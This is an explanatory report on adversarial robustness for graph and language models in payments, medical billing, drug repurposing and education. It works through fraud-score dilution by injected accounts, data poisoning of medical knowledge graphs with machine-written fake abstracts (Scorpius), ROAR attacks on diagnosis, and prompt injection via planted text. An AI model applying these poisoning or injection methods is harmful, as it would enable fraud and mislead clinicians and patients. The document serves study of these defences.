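# Adversarial robustness requirements for AI systems in healthcare, finance and education

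## What is a relational-reasoning model, and what would make one robust?

Adversarial robustness is the capacity of an AI system to keep giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately tampers with its inputs or with the data behind it. In most of the classic demonstrations, the attacker changed the single object being classified, such as an email or a photograph. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces these demonstrations from spam filters in 2004 to image classifiers in 2013. By then researchers could make a classifier return a label of their choosing by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice.

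Many models in healthcare, finance and education assess a drug, payment or student partly by its links to other drugs, payments or students. An attacker can therefore change a model's output for one case by changing some of those links, or their source text, without changing that case's own data.

A relational-reasoning model is a learned model whose output for one item depends on that item's links to other items. Most of these models average and multiply lists of numbers, so they "reason" only in a loose sense. The items and links form a graph, in which the items are nodes (such as accounts) and the links are edges (such as payments). In a knowledge graph, every edge also has a named relation, so each edge stores a fact like "drug X treats disease Y". A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node as a list of numbers, which it computes from the node's own features and those of its neighbours.

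A language model also counts as a relational-reasoning model when it uses prose to relate the entries in a patient's record to one another, assess a treatment against the medical literature, or match an essay to the criteria in a marking rubric, but not when it only tidies the wording of a letter.

### One use in each sector

The clearest case of live use is in payments. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the GNN that detects credit fraud in Weixin Pay, the payment service inside Tencent's Chinese messaging app. The graph's nodes are users and risk events, such as a suspicious cash-out, and an edge joins a user to each event that the user has triggered. The graph has billions of nodes and edges and changes daily. The model outputs a risk score and a ranking. A high-confidence score leads to immediate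 intervention against the user, while a middling one puts the user on a watchlist.

Tencent tested the model for 30 days on half of the live traffic, with the incumbent models on the other half. Liu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated risky users from ordinary ones by the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, on a scale of 0 to 100. The new model reached 63.16, slightly above the better incumbent's 62.86. The gain was larger among users who seldom pay, at 28.37 against 25.60. This fits the idea that links help most where a person's own record is thin. If so, other people's behaviour can also change the verdict most for these users.

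In medicine the standard example is drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. Polanco and Newman (2025), in *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing*, compiled a network of drugs and the diseases they treat, then predicted which missing links probably belong in it. Their best methods achieved an average precision almost a thousand times better than chance. They built the network from databases, automated text processing and hand curation. Other groups work at a scale where hand curation is impractical. The knowledge graph behind *HypoChainer* (2025), for example, draws on a collection of 39.3 million links from 70 public sources. Researchers can get such predictions through web platforms like the one in *POINT* (2025), which comes with a warning that some predicted relationships remain unconfirmed. A false link in one of these research tools wastes laboratory time long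 before it reaches a patient.

In schools and tutoring software, knowledge tracing is the task of estimating which skills a student has mastered and predicting how the student will do on the next exercise. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Probabilistic Framework for Incremental Knowledge Tracing in Classroom Settings*, arrange the skills in a tree, so that an answer on one skill also gives information about nearby skills. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) compares several knowledge tracing models on 390,509 answers from 4,743 students on ASSISTments, an online platform where teachers assign mathematics problems. The comparison used stored answers, so it is evidence that the models work on real classroom data, but it does not show that ASSISTments uses them to guide students.

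Language models are increasingly used with these graphs. In the drug-repurposing workflow of *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), three GNNs score possible links between drugs and proteins, and a drug advances only if at least two of them rank it highly. A language model then ranks the remaining drugs by biological plausibility. The two-out-of-three rule guards against errors specific to one GNN. It gives less protection against a false link in the graph, because models that learned from the same graph can all make the same mistake. ChatDRex, the system in *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex* (2025), lets users query a similar graph through conversation.

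### Message passing

Nearly all GNNs rest on one operation, message passing. Every node starts with a list of numbers that describes it: for an account, perhaps its age, its turnover and its number of disputed payments. In each round, the network collects the current lists of a node's neighbours, condenses them into one summary (a sum, a mean or a weighted mean), and combines the summary with the node's own list to produce a new one:

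new h(v) = UPDATE( h(v), AGGREGATE{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v } )

Here h(v) is the list for node v, and training sets the numbers inside UPDATE and, in many designs, inside AGGREGATE. The network updates all nodes at once, then repeats the round. After one round a node's list reflects its neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours, whose information reached the node's neighbours in round one. In general, k rounds bring in information from everything up to k steps away (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). A last layer turns the final list into an output such as a fraud score.

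Bahi identifies two properties that make this work: the summary does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and the same update rule applies to every node. Because the rule is shared, one trained network can handle a graph of any size, including nodes that did not exist during training. For the same reason, a fake account can influence a score the same day it is opened, without any retraining.

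The Weixin Pay model uses two rounds. Users in its graph have edges to risk events but not to each other, so information travels from one user to an event and from the event to another user. A person's score can therefore depend on strangers who triggered the same event.

A simple example shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose an account scores 0.9 for fraud on its own record, and its three neighbours score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The model runs one round, takes the plain mean of the four scores, and flags the account if the mean exceeds 0.5. The mean is 0.75, so the model flags the account. Now the fraudster opens new accounts, gives each a clean enough history to score 0.1, and links them to the first account with a few small transfers.

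| Injected accounts | Sum of scores | Number of accounts | Mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4 | 0.75 | Flag |
| 1 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.62 | Flag |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6 | 0.53 | Flag |
| 3 | 3.3 | 7 | 0.47 | Clear |

The third injected account clears the fraudster, whose own record never changed and still scores 0.9.

Deployed models are harder to dilute than this one. The Weixin Pay network, for instance, learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so three new accounts would not automatically count for as much as three old ones. But *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar tactic on WeChat Pay (the same service under its international name), where fraudsters build up ordinary-looking transaction histories and form normal connections with honest users. By the paper's measure, fraudsters there were 83.2% similar to honest users, against 41.8% in a widely used research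 dataset from Amazon. Averaging over neighbourhoods like these tends to erase what little still distinguishes a fraudster.

### Scoring a missing link

Drug repurposing needs a score for an edge that is not in the graph yet. One of the simplest methods is DistMult, which comes from *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014). It gives each entity a list of n numbers and each relation another list of n numbers. The score of a possible fact, with head h, relation r and tail t, is a sum of products, which *Efficient Non-Sampling Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2021) writes out in full:

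score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ

For example, with n = 3, drug X might be at (2, 1, 0), the relation "treats" at (1, 0.5, −1), disease Y at (1.5, 2, 1) and disease Z at (−1, 2, 3). Then "X treats Y" scores 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, and "X treats Z" scores −2 + 1 + 0 = −1. The scores matter only for ranking, and here the model ranks Y above Z as a disease the drug might treat.

Training adjusts these numbers until the facts in the graph score higher than facts that are absent from it, so every recorded link of drug X affects X's list. Suppose an attacker plants a few false facts about X, which change its first number from 2 to −1. "X treats Y" now scores −0.5 and "X treats Z" scores 2. The ranking has reversed, although the attacker added no fact linking X to either disease.

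DistMult is simple, but its product is the same in any order, so "X treats Y" and "Y treats X" always get the same score. *A Non-commutative Bilinear Model for Answering Path Queries in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) describes this as a severe limitation, because most real relations run one way. For "treats", a developer can avoid the problem by only scoring statements that have a drug first and a disease second, but this doesn't work for "protein A inhibits protein B", where both entities are proteins.

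Developers often combine the two techniques, using message passing to compute the lists for the entities and DistMult to turn them into scores. Message passing may not always help. *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?* (2022) reports that one such model did about as well on WN18RR, a standard benchmark, when a plain neural network replaced the message passing. The choice affects security even when accuracy is equal. With message passing, a new link in the live graph can change the output immediately, whereas with fixed lists it has no effect until the developers retrain the model, so an attacker has to get at the training data.

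### What an attacker can do

The NIST taxonomy also distinguishes attacks on a finished model from attacks on a model as it is being built. The current edition, published by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025, sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

**Evasion** means changing the inputs of a finished model so that it errs. **Data poisoning** means corrupting the data that developers use to train a model or build its knowledge graph, as with the false facts about drug X. Some poisoning degrades a model's performance overall, and Vassilev and colleagues note that routine accuracy monitoring usually catches it. Targeted poisoning, which they describe as notoriously hard to defend against, changes the output only for a few chosen cases, so overall accuracy stays almost the same.

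A system that learns from its own operation can turn a missed attack into bad training data. Weixin Pay feeds the model's outcomes back into training, along with labels that later come from experts and events. A fraudster who evades detection for long enough could end up in the next training set as an example of an honest user.

**Node injection** means adding new nodes, such as fake accounts or claims, to change how a model classifies existing ones. The term comes from research on graphs. NIST's index of attacks has no entry for it, and the taxonomy's list of common data types, which includes images, text and tabular data, omits graphs. The attack still fits the taxonomy, as evasion if the fake nodes reach a trained model and as poisoning if they reach the training data. However, Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion as modifying a test sample, and in the four-account example nobody modified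 the account. Their description covers this case only if the sample includes the account's whole neighbourhood. In that case, a bank that verifies each customer's own record has secured only part of the model's input.

In **prompt injection**, a language model treats text inside a document as an instruction. This works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. In the direct form, the person using the system types the instruction. In the indirect form, a third party plants it in something the model will process later, such as a web page, a referral letter or a student's essay, and the victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues also classify poisoning the document store from which a language model retrieves its sources as prompt injection. This classification is awkward because a false sentence in a medical paper contains no instruction. When developers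 extract that sentence into a knowledge graph, data poisoning is the better name.

A claim of robustness means little without a **threat model**, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An **adaptive attack** is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The **attack budget** is the largest change that the threat model allows, such as three added accounts or ten added links. A threat model can assume too sophisticated an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which real attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of using the sophisticated methods in the research literature.

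### Robustness as a worst case

Let G be the graph, v the case under judgement, and f(G, v) the model's verdict. Let B(G) be the set of all graphs that an attacker can produce from G within the budget, including G itself. The verdict on v is robust if

f(G′, v) = f(G, v) for every G′ in B(G).

A single exception is enough to break it. This condition concerns stability and not truth: a model that flags every account is perfectly robust and useless. To bring in correctness, let y(v) be the right answer for v and count the cases that the model gets right under the worst change available:

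robust accuracy = average over all v of the minimum, over G′ in B(G), of 1[ f(G′, v) = y(v) ]

The bracket is worth 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without the minimum, the formula gives ordinary accuracy on the untouched graph. Because G is in B(G), robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy, and it can be far lower. Some researchers use a less strict measure. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) derives bounds on the expected robustness of GNNs, which is an average and so can look good even when a few changes to the graph cause severe failures.

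In the four-account example, injecting k accounts that each score 0.1 changes the mean to (3.0 + 0.1k) / (4 + k), which stays above 0.5 as long as k is below 2.5. The flag is therefore robust to a budget of two such accounts but not three. If the fraudster can produce accounts that score 0, two are enough to avoid the flag, because the mean falls to 3.0 / 6 = 0.5 and the model flags only means above 0.5. The budget therefore has to limit both the number of fake accounts and how low they can score.

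Resistance to random noise is a much weaker property than adversarial robustness. Suppose three new accounts become linked to the flagged one by chance, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. They remove the flag only if their scores total 0.5 or less, which happens one time in 48. A tester who adds random accounts will therefore see the flag survive about 98% of the time, while a fraudster who chooses the scores can remove it every time with the same number of accounts.

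Data can also shift without anyone meaning harm. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) re-examines fraud detection on Elliptic, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions in which the fraud rate falls 39-fold partway through, while the transactions themselves look much the same. The test kept every transaction from the later period out of the training graph. Under that rule, a random forest, a long-established method that combines many decision trees, beat every graph model. It scored 0.821 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed frauds against false alarms. This is only one dataset, but the result suggests trying the simpler model before working out how to defend the graph. Many authors also call tolerance of such changes "robustness", as in the title of *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns drift in student behaviour, but a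 model that copes well with drift can still be fooled by three well-chosen accounts.

**Empirical robustness** is a model's performance under the attacks that testers actually tried. A tester might inject three accounts that score 0.3 each. The mean falls to 3.9 / 7, or 0.56, the fraudster stays flagged, and the tester reports that the model withstands three accounts. That conclusion is wrong, because three accounts that score 0.1 each would have cleared the fraudster. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long record in the research literature of defences that passed weak tests and later failed against stronger attacks.

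A **robustness certificate** is a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes a given output. If a fraudster adds two accounts that each score at least 0.1, the total rises by at least 0.2, so the mean cannot fall below 3.2 / 6, or 0.53. This holds for any such pair, so testers don't have to guess which is the most dangerous. Proofs for real networks are much harder to find, and even a sound proof covers only attacks within its budget. This one doesn't cover a fraudster who adds a third account or cuts the link to the neighbour that scores 0.8.

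## Why is high average accuracy not enough in these sectors?

Ordinary accuracy is an average over a test set, so it predicts a model's performance only if future cases resemble that set. In payments, medical billing and examinations, some of the people a model evaluates can influence its inputs, and they can keep trying new ones until the model accepts one. The argument for judging such models by their worst case has four premises.

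The first reason is that someone can gain from a model's errors. If a model passes a fraudulent payment, the fraudster has a reason to send more like it, whereas misreading a blurred scan doesn't make blurred scans more common.

An attacker must also be able to influence the data. Relational-reasoning models are exposed to this because many different people and organizations supply their inputs. For example, a fraudster can open accounts, and a hospital writes the records that an insurer's model uses.

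Third, the harm falls on other people or is hard to reverse. A company that suffers all the harm from its model's mistakes can decide how much to spend on robustness. But when a customer loses savings or a patient gets the wrong drug, the company may spend less on prevention than the victims would want, which is a reason for an outside authority to set a minimum level of robustness.

Finally, an attacker who finds a pattern that gets past the system can use it repeatedly or sell it, so a weakness that was rare in the test data can become common in live use.

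When all four premises hold, the relevant measure is accuracy on the worst inputs an attacker could realistically produce. Average accuracy is a reasonable guide when nobody has both a motive and access, because errors should then occur at roughly the rate seen in testing.

### How an average hides an attack

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, including 1,000 frauds, and its detector misses 5% of the frauds, or 50. Then the people behind 200 of the frauds switch to a pattern that the detector misses 90% of the time. The detector now misses 180 of those frauds and 40 of the other 800, for a total of 220, more than four times as many as before. In general, if n frauds use the pattern, the detector misses 50 + 0.85n.

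| Frauds using the pattern | Frauds missed | Share of frauds caught | Fall in overall accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95% | 0 |
| 200 | 220 | 78% | 0.017 |
| 500 | 475 | 52.5% | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 0.085 |

Fraud is so rare that missing it barely changes a detector's accuracy. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. The share of frauds caught is a better measure, but it would still be 95% in a test before launch, because the stored frauds date from before anyone used the pattern that evades the detector. After launch, the bank may learn of a missed fraud only when a victim complains.

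A useful defence can even lower accuracy. Suppose a change to the detector cuts the pattern's success rate from 90% to 20%, which stops another 140 frauds, but also blocks 0.1% of the honest payments, adding 999 false alarms. Overall accuracy falls by 0.086 percentage points, so a team that chose its models by accuracy would reject the change. That might be a mistake, depending on how much a fraud costs compared with a blocked payment.

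Whether the pattern is worth finding depends on how often the attacker can reuse it. If each successful fraud brings in $500, the pattern raises the expected return on an attempt from $25 to $450. An attacker who spent $20,000 finding it would need 48 attempts to recover the money, so the search would not be worthwhile for someone making a single payment.

In medicine, too, a high average score can hide an attack. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that medical language models trained on poisoned data score about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

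### Who would attack, and how

In healthcare, the people with a reason to distort a bill differ from those with a reason to distort medical knowledge. In education, exams have stakes that practice exercises usually lack.

| Setting | Who attacks | What they can change | What they gain | Who is harmed | How soon somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare: billing | Hospitals, clinics, billing firms | Diagnosis and procedure codes, wording of notes | Higher payments, fewer refusals | Insurers, and through them people who pay premiums | Months later at an audit, if ever |
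| Healthcare: clinical knowledge | A company promoting a product, or a saboteur | Papers, web pages and database entries that feed a model | Sales, or damage to a rival | Patients | Possibly years later, since a bad outcome has many other explanations |
| Finance: payments and credit | Fraud rings, dishonest borrowers | Accounts, transfers, stated personal details | Money | Customers, merchants, the bank | Days or weeks for a stolen payment, months for a bad loan |
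| Education: exams | Examinees, coaching firms | Wording and structure of answers, hidden instructions | Marks, a university place | Other applicants | Often never |
| Education: practice software | Students | Answers, speed, use of hints | Less work | Mostly the students themselves | At the next supervised test |

A method of fooling a model keeps working until somebody notices it, so slow discovery makes reusing it more profitable. Banks hear about payment fraud because many victims check their statements and complain, and each complaint gives the bank a new example to learn from. Essay grading lacks this feedback, because a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that somebody else's essay fooled the grader.

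### Billing in American medicine

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers et al., *Science*, March 2019) makes a version of this argument for medicine. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues had already fooled three medical image classifiers in earlier experiments, but much of the article concerns insurance claims. American insurers screen claims with automated fraud detectors, whose input is codes chosen by the doctor or hospital. The insurer and the provider both have money at stake in the result.

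The article's main example is upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service related to the one performed. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a research review, includes a case in which a clinic billed a visit before a vasectomy at the highest level of complexity, although the record contained no blood pressure, pulse, height or weight and supported the lowest level at best.

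In a subtler case from the *Science* article, providers could change an insurer's decision by leaving out an accurate billing code, without stating anything false. The Endocrine Society advised on its website against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination of codes. It recommended listing the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead.

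Finlayson and colleagues said nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack in actual health care, but they expected existing habits to develop into such attacks step by step. If insurers required a photograph of a mole before paying for its removal, fraudsters might first send pictures of other patients' moles. Once audits caught that, the fraudsters might alter the right patient's picture too slightly for a person to see. A doctor might also act out of kindness, adding carefully chosen phrases to a record so that an algorithm would approve a painkiller the patient badly needed. Finlayson told Axios, in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), that doctors' and hospitals' existing billing games could count as "proto-adversarial attacks".

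Since then, providers have started using AI to write notes and suggest billing codes, and insurers have started using it to sort and evaluate requests for approval, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026). The report puts fraud and abuse in American healthcare at $59–84 billion a year.

Insurers say that the providers' tools have raised their costs. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) of American insurers, explains that hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each type of admission, and that extra diagnoses can move an admission into a better-paid tier. BCBSA attributes roughly $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding with AI. According to HFMA (2026), these estimates rest on commercial claims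 from the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2025. In September 2026, BCBSA published a further estimate of $942 million in extra costs for similar care. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes the association's vice president of clinical affairs, who allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely.

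The American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and a provider-side expert told HFMA that the rise reflects more accurate records. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system itself. Every party to the dispute has a financial interest in the answer.

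The association's most specific evidence concerns anaemia after childbirth. DHInsights reports that diagnoses rose sharply at some hospitals while transfusions there did not rise significantly, but it cautions that the link to AI is not definitive. Either upcoding or software that records mild cases busy doctors used to leave out would produce this pattern. Neither explanation requires anyone to have probed an insurer's model for weaknesses, so the advanced attacks that Finlayson and colleagues expected remain a forecast. But the incentive they described is real, and hospitals can now use software to act on it across every admission.

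### How do real attackers behave?

Critics object that the worst-case argument assumes the kind of attacker found in laboratory research. Many published attacks compute a gradient, which shows how to adjust each part of an input to change the model's output. Computing it normally requires access to the model's internal parameters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that resulted from gradient-based attacks.

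The NIST taxonomy describes a phishing study that drew on about 9,000 web pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data, but a small sample of the rest included cropped, masked and blurred images. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

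A deployed model is also only one part of a larger system. At Facebook, a spam message had to get past several layers of filters, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the sender got no immediate feedback to learn from. Researchers rarely measure the money or effort involved. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave a cost in money and none that counted human effort.

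*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, and its results support the criticism. Only 4.1% of respondents gave third parties the access needed for white-box evasion, in which the attacker can see inside the model, while 34.6% gave the access needed for evasion without seeing inside it. For 71.6%, outsiders had no access to the training data, but most of the poisoning papers the survey used for comparison assumed an attacker who could alter 10–30% of it.

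These figures are weak evidence about banks or schools, because only 4.8% of respondents (about 13 people) worked in finance and insurance and 3.3% (about 9) in education. The questions also concerned access that a company grants, but a bank's customers add nodes and edges to its payment graph every time they open an account or send money, whatever the bank's policy on outside access. Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six types of attack they studied were relevant in practice.

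Incident records are also limited. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025. Misuse, such as deepfakes, accounted for 81 and unreliable output for 36. Another seven came from the supply chain, which leaves at most nine for evasion and data poisoning together. However, Huwyler counts prompt injection as misuse, so the totals don't show how common prompt injection was.

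Other collections are small. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* assembled 32 security incidents, many of which happened because organisations neglected ordinary security practice. *MITRE ATLAS*, which is better known, includes many cases that researchers staged without malice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that it is often unclear who would want to carry out such an attack in earnest.

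It is unclear how much the gaps in these records prove. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine databases and found that most also collect other kinds of AI incident, and that five draw on public material such as news stories and research papers. A bank that loses money to a camouflaged account will probably record the loss as fraud and has little reason to tell a journalist how the account got past the model. Other attacks may go unreported because they succeed so completely that no one notices them.

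The better reply to the critics is that fraudsters and examinees already adapt without computing a model's gradients. On WeChat Pay, for example, fraudsters pass for ordinary customers. Coaching schools taught students what examiners reward long before software marked essays. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that real attackers, unlike those in much of the research, don't have to keep their changes too small to notice. A fraudster can, for instance, open twenty accounts if nobody is monitoring for it.

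The evidence on real attackers counts against particular threat models more than against worst-case requirements. The worst case always depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do, and a bank can limit that to easy actions, such as opening ten new accounts, making ordinary purchases for a month, or trying a few dozen times. If crude methods work, fixing a detector that fails against them is more urgent than fixing one that fails only against an attacker with a copy of its code.

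The critics are right that robustness costs money and sometimes reduces accuracy, and that a badly chosen threat model wastes both money and accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues similarly worried that rules written too soon could lock hospitals into guarding against the wrong attack. Most recently, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) accept in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to attacks optimised against a model. They still recommend preparing for these optimised attacks because of the possible harm, which grows as AI agents gain the power to act by themselves.

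### Where the case is strongest

The argument for a worst-case requirement is strongest in finance. Attackers gain cash, customers can change the graph by using the service normally, strangers bear some of the losses, and a fraud ring can repeat a method across hundreds of accounts. Researchers have also measured how attackers in finance adapt. The argument is next strongest in medical billing. Attackers there have the same motive and access and can also reuse their methods, but attacks are harder to tell from accurate paperwork, and most of the direct harm is financial.

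In clinical knowledge systems, the case against relying on average accuracy rests on the severity of possible harm. Few people would profit from corrupting a drug-repurposing graph, and a false link would have to pass laboratory work and trials before it affected a patient. A language model that advises doctors directly has fewer such checks, and bad advice may cause permanent injury. A hospital could reasonably demand evidence of the model's worst-case performance for that use, even without a record of attacks.

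In education, whether high average accuracy is enough depends on the stakes. An exam that decides who gets a university place meets all four premises, especially if a coaching firm can sell the same trick to every client. The case for requiring more is weakest for practice software. A student who manipulates a knowledge tracing model's estimate gets exercises that are too easy or too hard, and a teacher can correct the estimate after the next test. Average accuracy is probably enough there, unless the school also uses the estimates to assign grades or sort students into classes.

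## How can a medical model be misled through the knowledge it relies on?

Medical models use a lot of knowledge from outside the patient's record. It comes from knowledge graphs, the text used to train language models, and documents that models look up to answer a question. Researchers have corrupted all three sources, mostly in simulations.

### From a published paper to a drug ranking

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) traced a false claim from a paper's abstract to a list of recommended drugs. They began with a knowledge graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes, which software had extracted from 3,818,528 medical papers.

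The extraction starts with a program that marks every drug, disease and gene named in each sentence. A second program analyses the sentence's grammar and finds the shortest chain of words connecting two of the names. A lookup table converts that chain into a relation, such as "treats", which becomes a link in the graph. When sentences give different relations for the same pair, the graph keeps the most common one. A scoring model such as DistMult then learns from all the links and ranks the drugs for a given disease.

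None of these programs checks whether a sentence is true. The vote protects well-studied pairs of drugs and diseases, because false claims have to outnumber those in genuine papers. But if no paper has connected a drug with a disease, a single false sentence is enough to decide the vote.

To test the extraction step, the team took 2,000 drug–disease pairs that had no link in the graph. For each pair, they took a real abstract and swapped in the two names. One swap turned a trial of a treatment for an eye disease into a trial of a nucleotide for aspermia, the absence of semen. Each of the four extraction programs they tried recorded the false link for at least 30% of the pairs. When the team randomly replaced 60% of the words, which would hide the copying from plagiarism software, the programs still recorded at least 20% of the false links.

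The ranking step was even weaker. Here the team added one false link directly to the graph, between the target disease and the drug they wanted to promote.

| Position of the promoted drug | Before | After one false link |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3% of drugs | 48.2% of drugs |
| In the top ten | 1.9% of drugs | 64.3% of drugs |

One added link can matter even in a graph extracted from nearly four million papers. The average node has only about ten links, so one more can be a large part of what the scoring model learns about a particular drug or disease. The effect was larger for DistMult and a related method, ComplEx, than for ConvE, a neural network that shares most of its learned numbers across the whole graph.

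### Scorpius

Outsiders can't normally edit a company's knowledge graph, but they can write papers. Scorpius, the system that Yang, Xu and colleagues built, starts from a drug and a disease and produces a fake abstract. It first chooses which false link to plant. For each missing link z in the neighbourhood of the drug and the disease, it estimates how much z would help the drug's ranking and how plausible z looks to the scoring model. It then takes the link with the highest total:

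effect(z) + plausibility(z)

An attacker may choose a link that looks ordinary over one that would be more useful to them but looks strange. ChatGPT writes an abstract around a sentence that states the chosen link, and a smaller biomedical language model rewrites the abstract.

In the paper's worked example, the drug is pregabalin, which doctors prescribe for nerve pain, and the disease is pterygium, a growth on the eye. The fake abstract describes an experiment on mice with diseased arteries and never mentions the eye. It refers in passing to pregabalin as an inhibitor of elastin, a protein that links the drug to pterygium in the graph. A search for papers mentioning both pregabalin and pterygium would not find the fake.

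The team tried this on 400 drug–disease pairs, and one abstract moved 71.3% of pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. That is higher than the 64.3% for links added directly, although the team regards direct insertion as the best an attacker could do. The two percentages are probably based on different sets of pairs, with the second including only those that already ranked in the top 1,000. Promoting a drug for every disease at once was harder, and one abstract had much less effect than a direct link. Still, four of the ten drugs that responded most to false links reached the top ten overall with only four links each.

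Several things reduced the effect. The main defence was a filter that discards links it classifies as invalid. At its strictest setting, the drugs gained much less, but the filter also discarded many real links, which made the graph less useful.

A graph built from peer-reviewed papers was also harder to corrupt than a graph of the same size built from preprints, which are papers posted before review. This comparison may understate the value of peer review, because the team placed its fake abstracts directly in both collections, while a real attacker would first have to get one past the reviewers.

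Doubling the graph to 120,000 nodes and raising the number of node types from three to ten also weakened the attack, but it still worked well when the filter was lenient.

Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones. The 400 pairs involved 80 of the drugs that appear most often in the literature, so the main result probably understates the risk for newly launched drugs, which a dishonest company would most want to promote.

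When Yang, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect the malicious abstracts, 78.2% passed even its strict setting. Human evaluators also had trouble telling them from abstracts written by people. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might detect more of them, but a better model would also help the attacker. A reader who sees only the pregabalin abstract also has little evidence that it is fake, because nothing in it is absurd.

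The team did all of this on its own copy of the literature, but some companies rely on such graphs. MindRank, for instance, used one called PharmKG to help discover a drug candidate.

### Questions with several parts

Doctors are more likely to ask a system which treatment suits whatever disease is causing a set of symptoms than to ask it to rank drugs for a given disease. A system can answer by moving through a knowledge graph from the symptoms to a likely disease and then to a treatment. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, attacked such systems with a method called ROAR.

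ROAR corrupts the answer in two ways, by adding false facts to the graph and by adding misleading evidence, such as an extra symptom, to the question. The simulated attacker knew the general type of model and half of the facts in the graph, but not the model's internal design, its training questions or the questions users would ask.

The medical graph had about 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts from public sources, including the drug database DrugBank. Xi and colleagues targeted every question that mentioned a sore throat. They tried to make the system answer "cold" for a diagnosis and "throat lozenges" for a treatment. The system had ranked both answers low. The table gives the share of these questions for which the attacker's answer reached the top five.

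| Question | No attack | False facts only | Misleading evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |

On medical questions without a sore throat, accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most.

Xi and colleagues also tested attacks meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Diagnosis was more vulnerable than treatment to these attacks. When the attacker used both routes, the share of questions with the correct diagnosis in the top five fell from 66% to 1%, while the share with the correct treatment fell from 78% to 45%. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the graph, in which the average treatment is linked to about 16 diagnoses. These links presumably give an attacker more ways to promote a chosen treatment, but also leave more intact paths to the correct one.

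The attack doesn't depend on access to patient records, because false facts alone raised the chosen treatment to 86%. To add misleading evidence, somebody would have to put a false symptom or test result into a patient's record, which few outsiders can do. Misleading evidence is easier to imagine in computer security, the paper's other main case, where a malware writer can make the program behave in extra ways to confuse an analyst.

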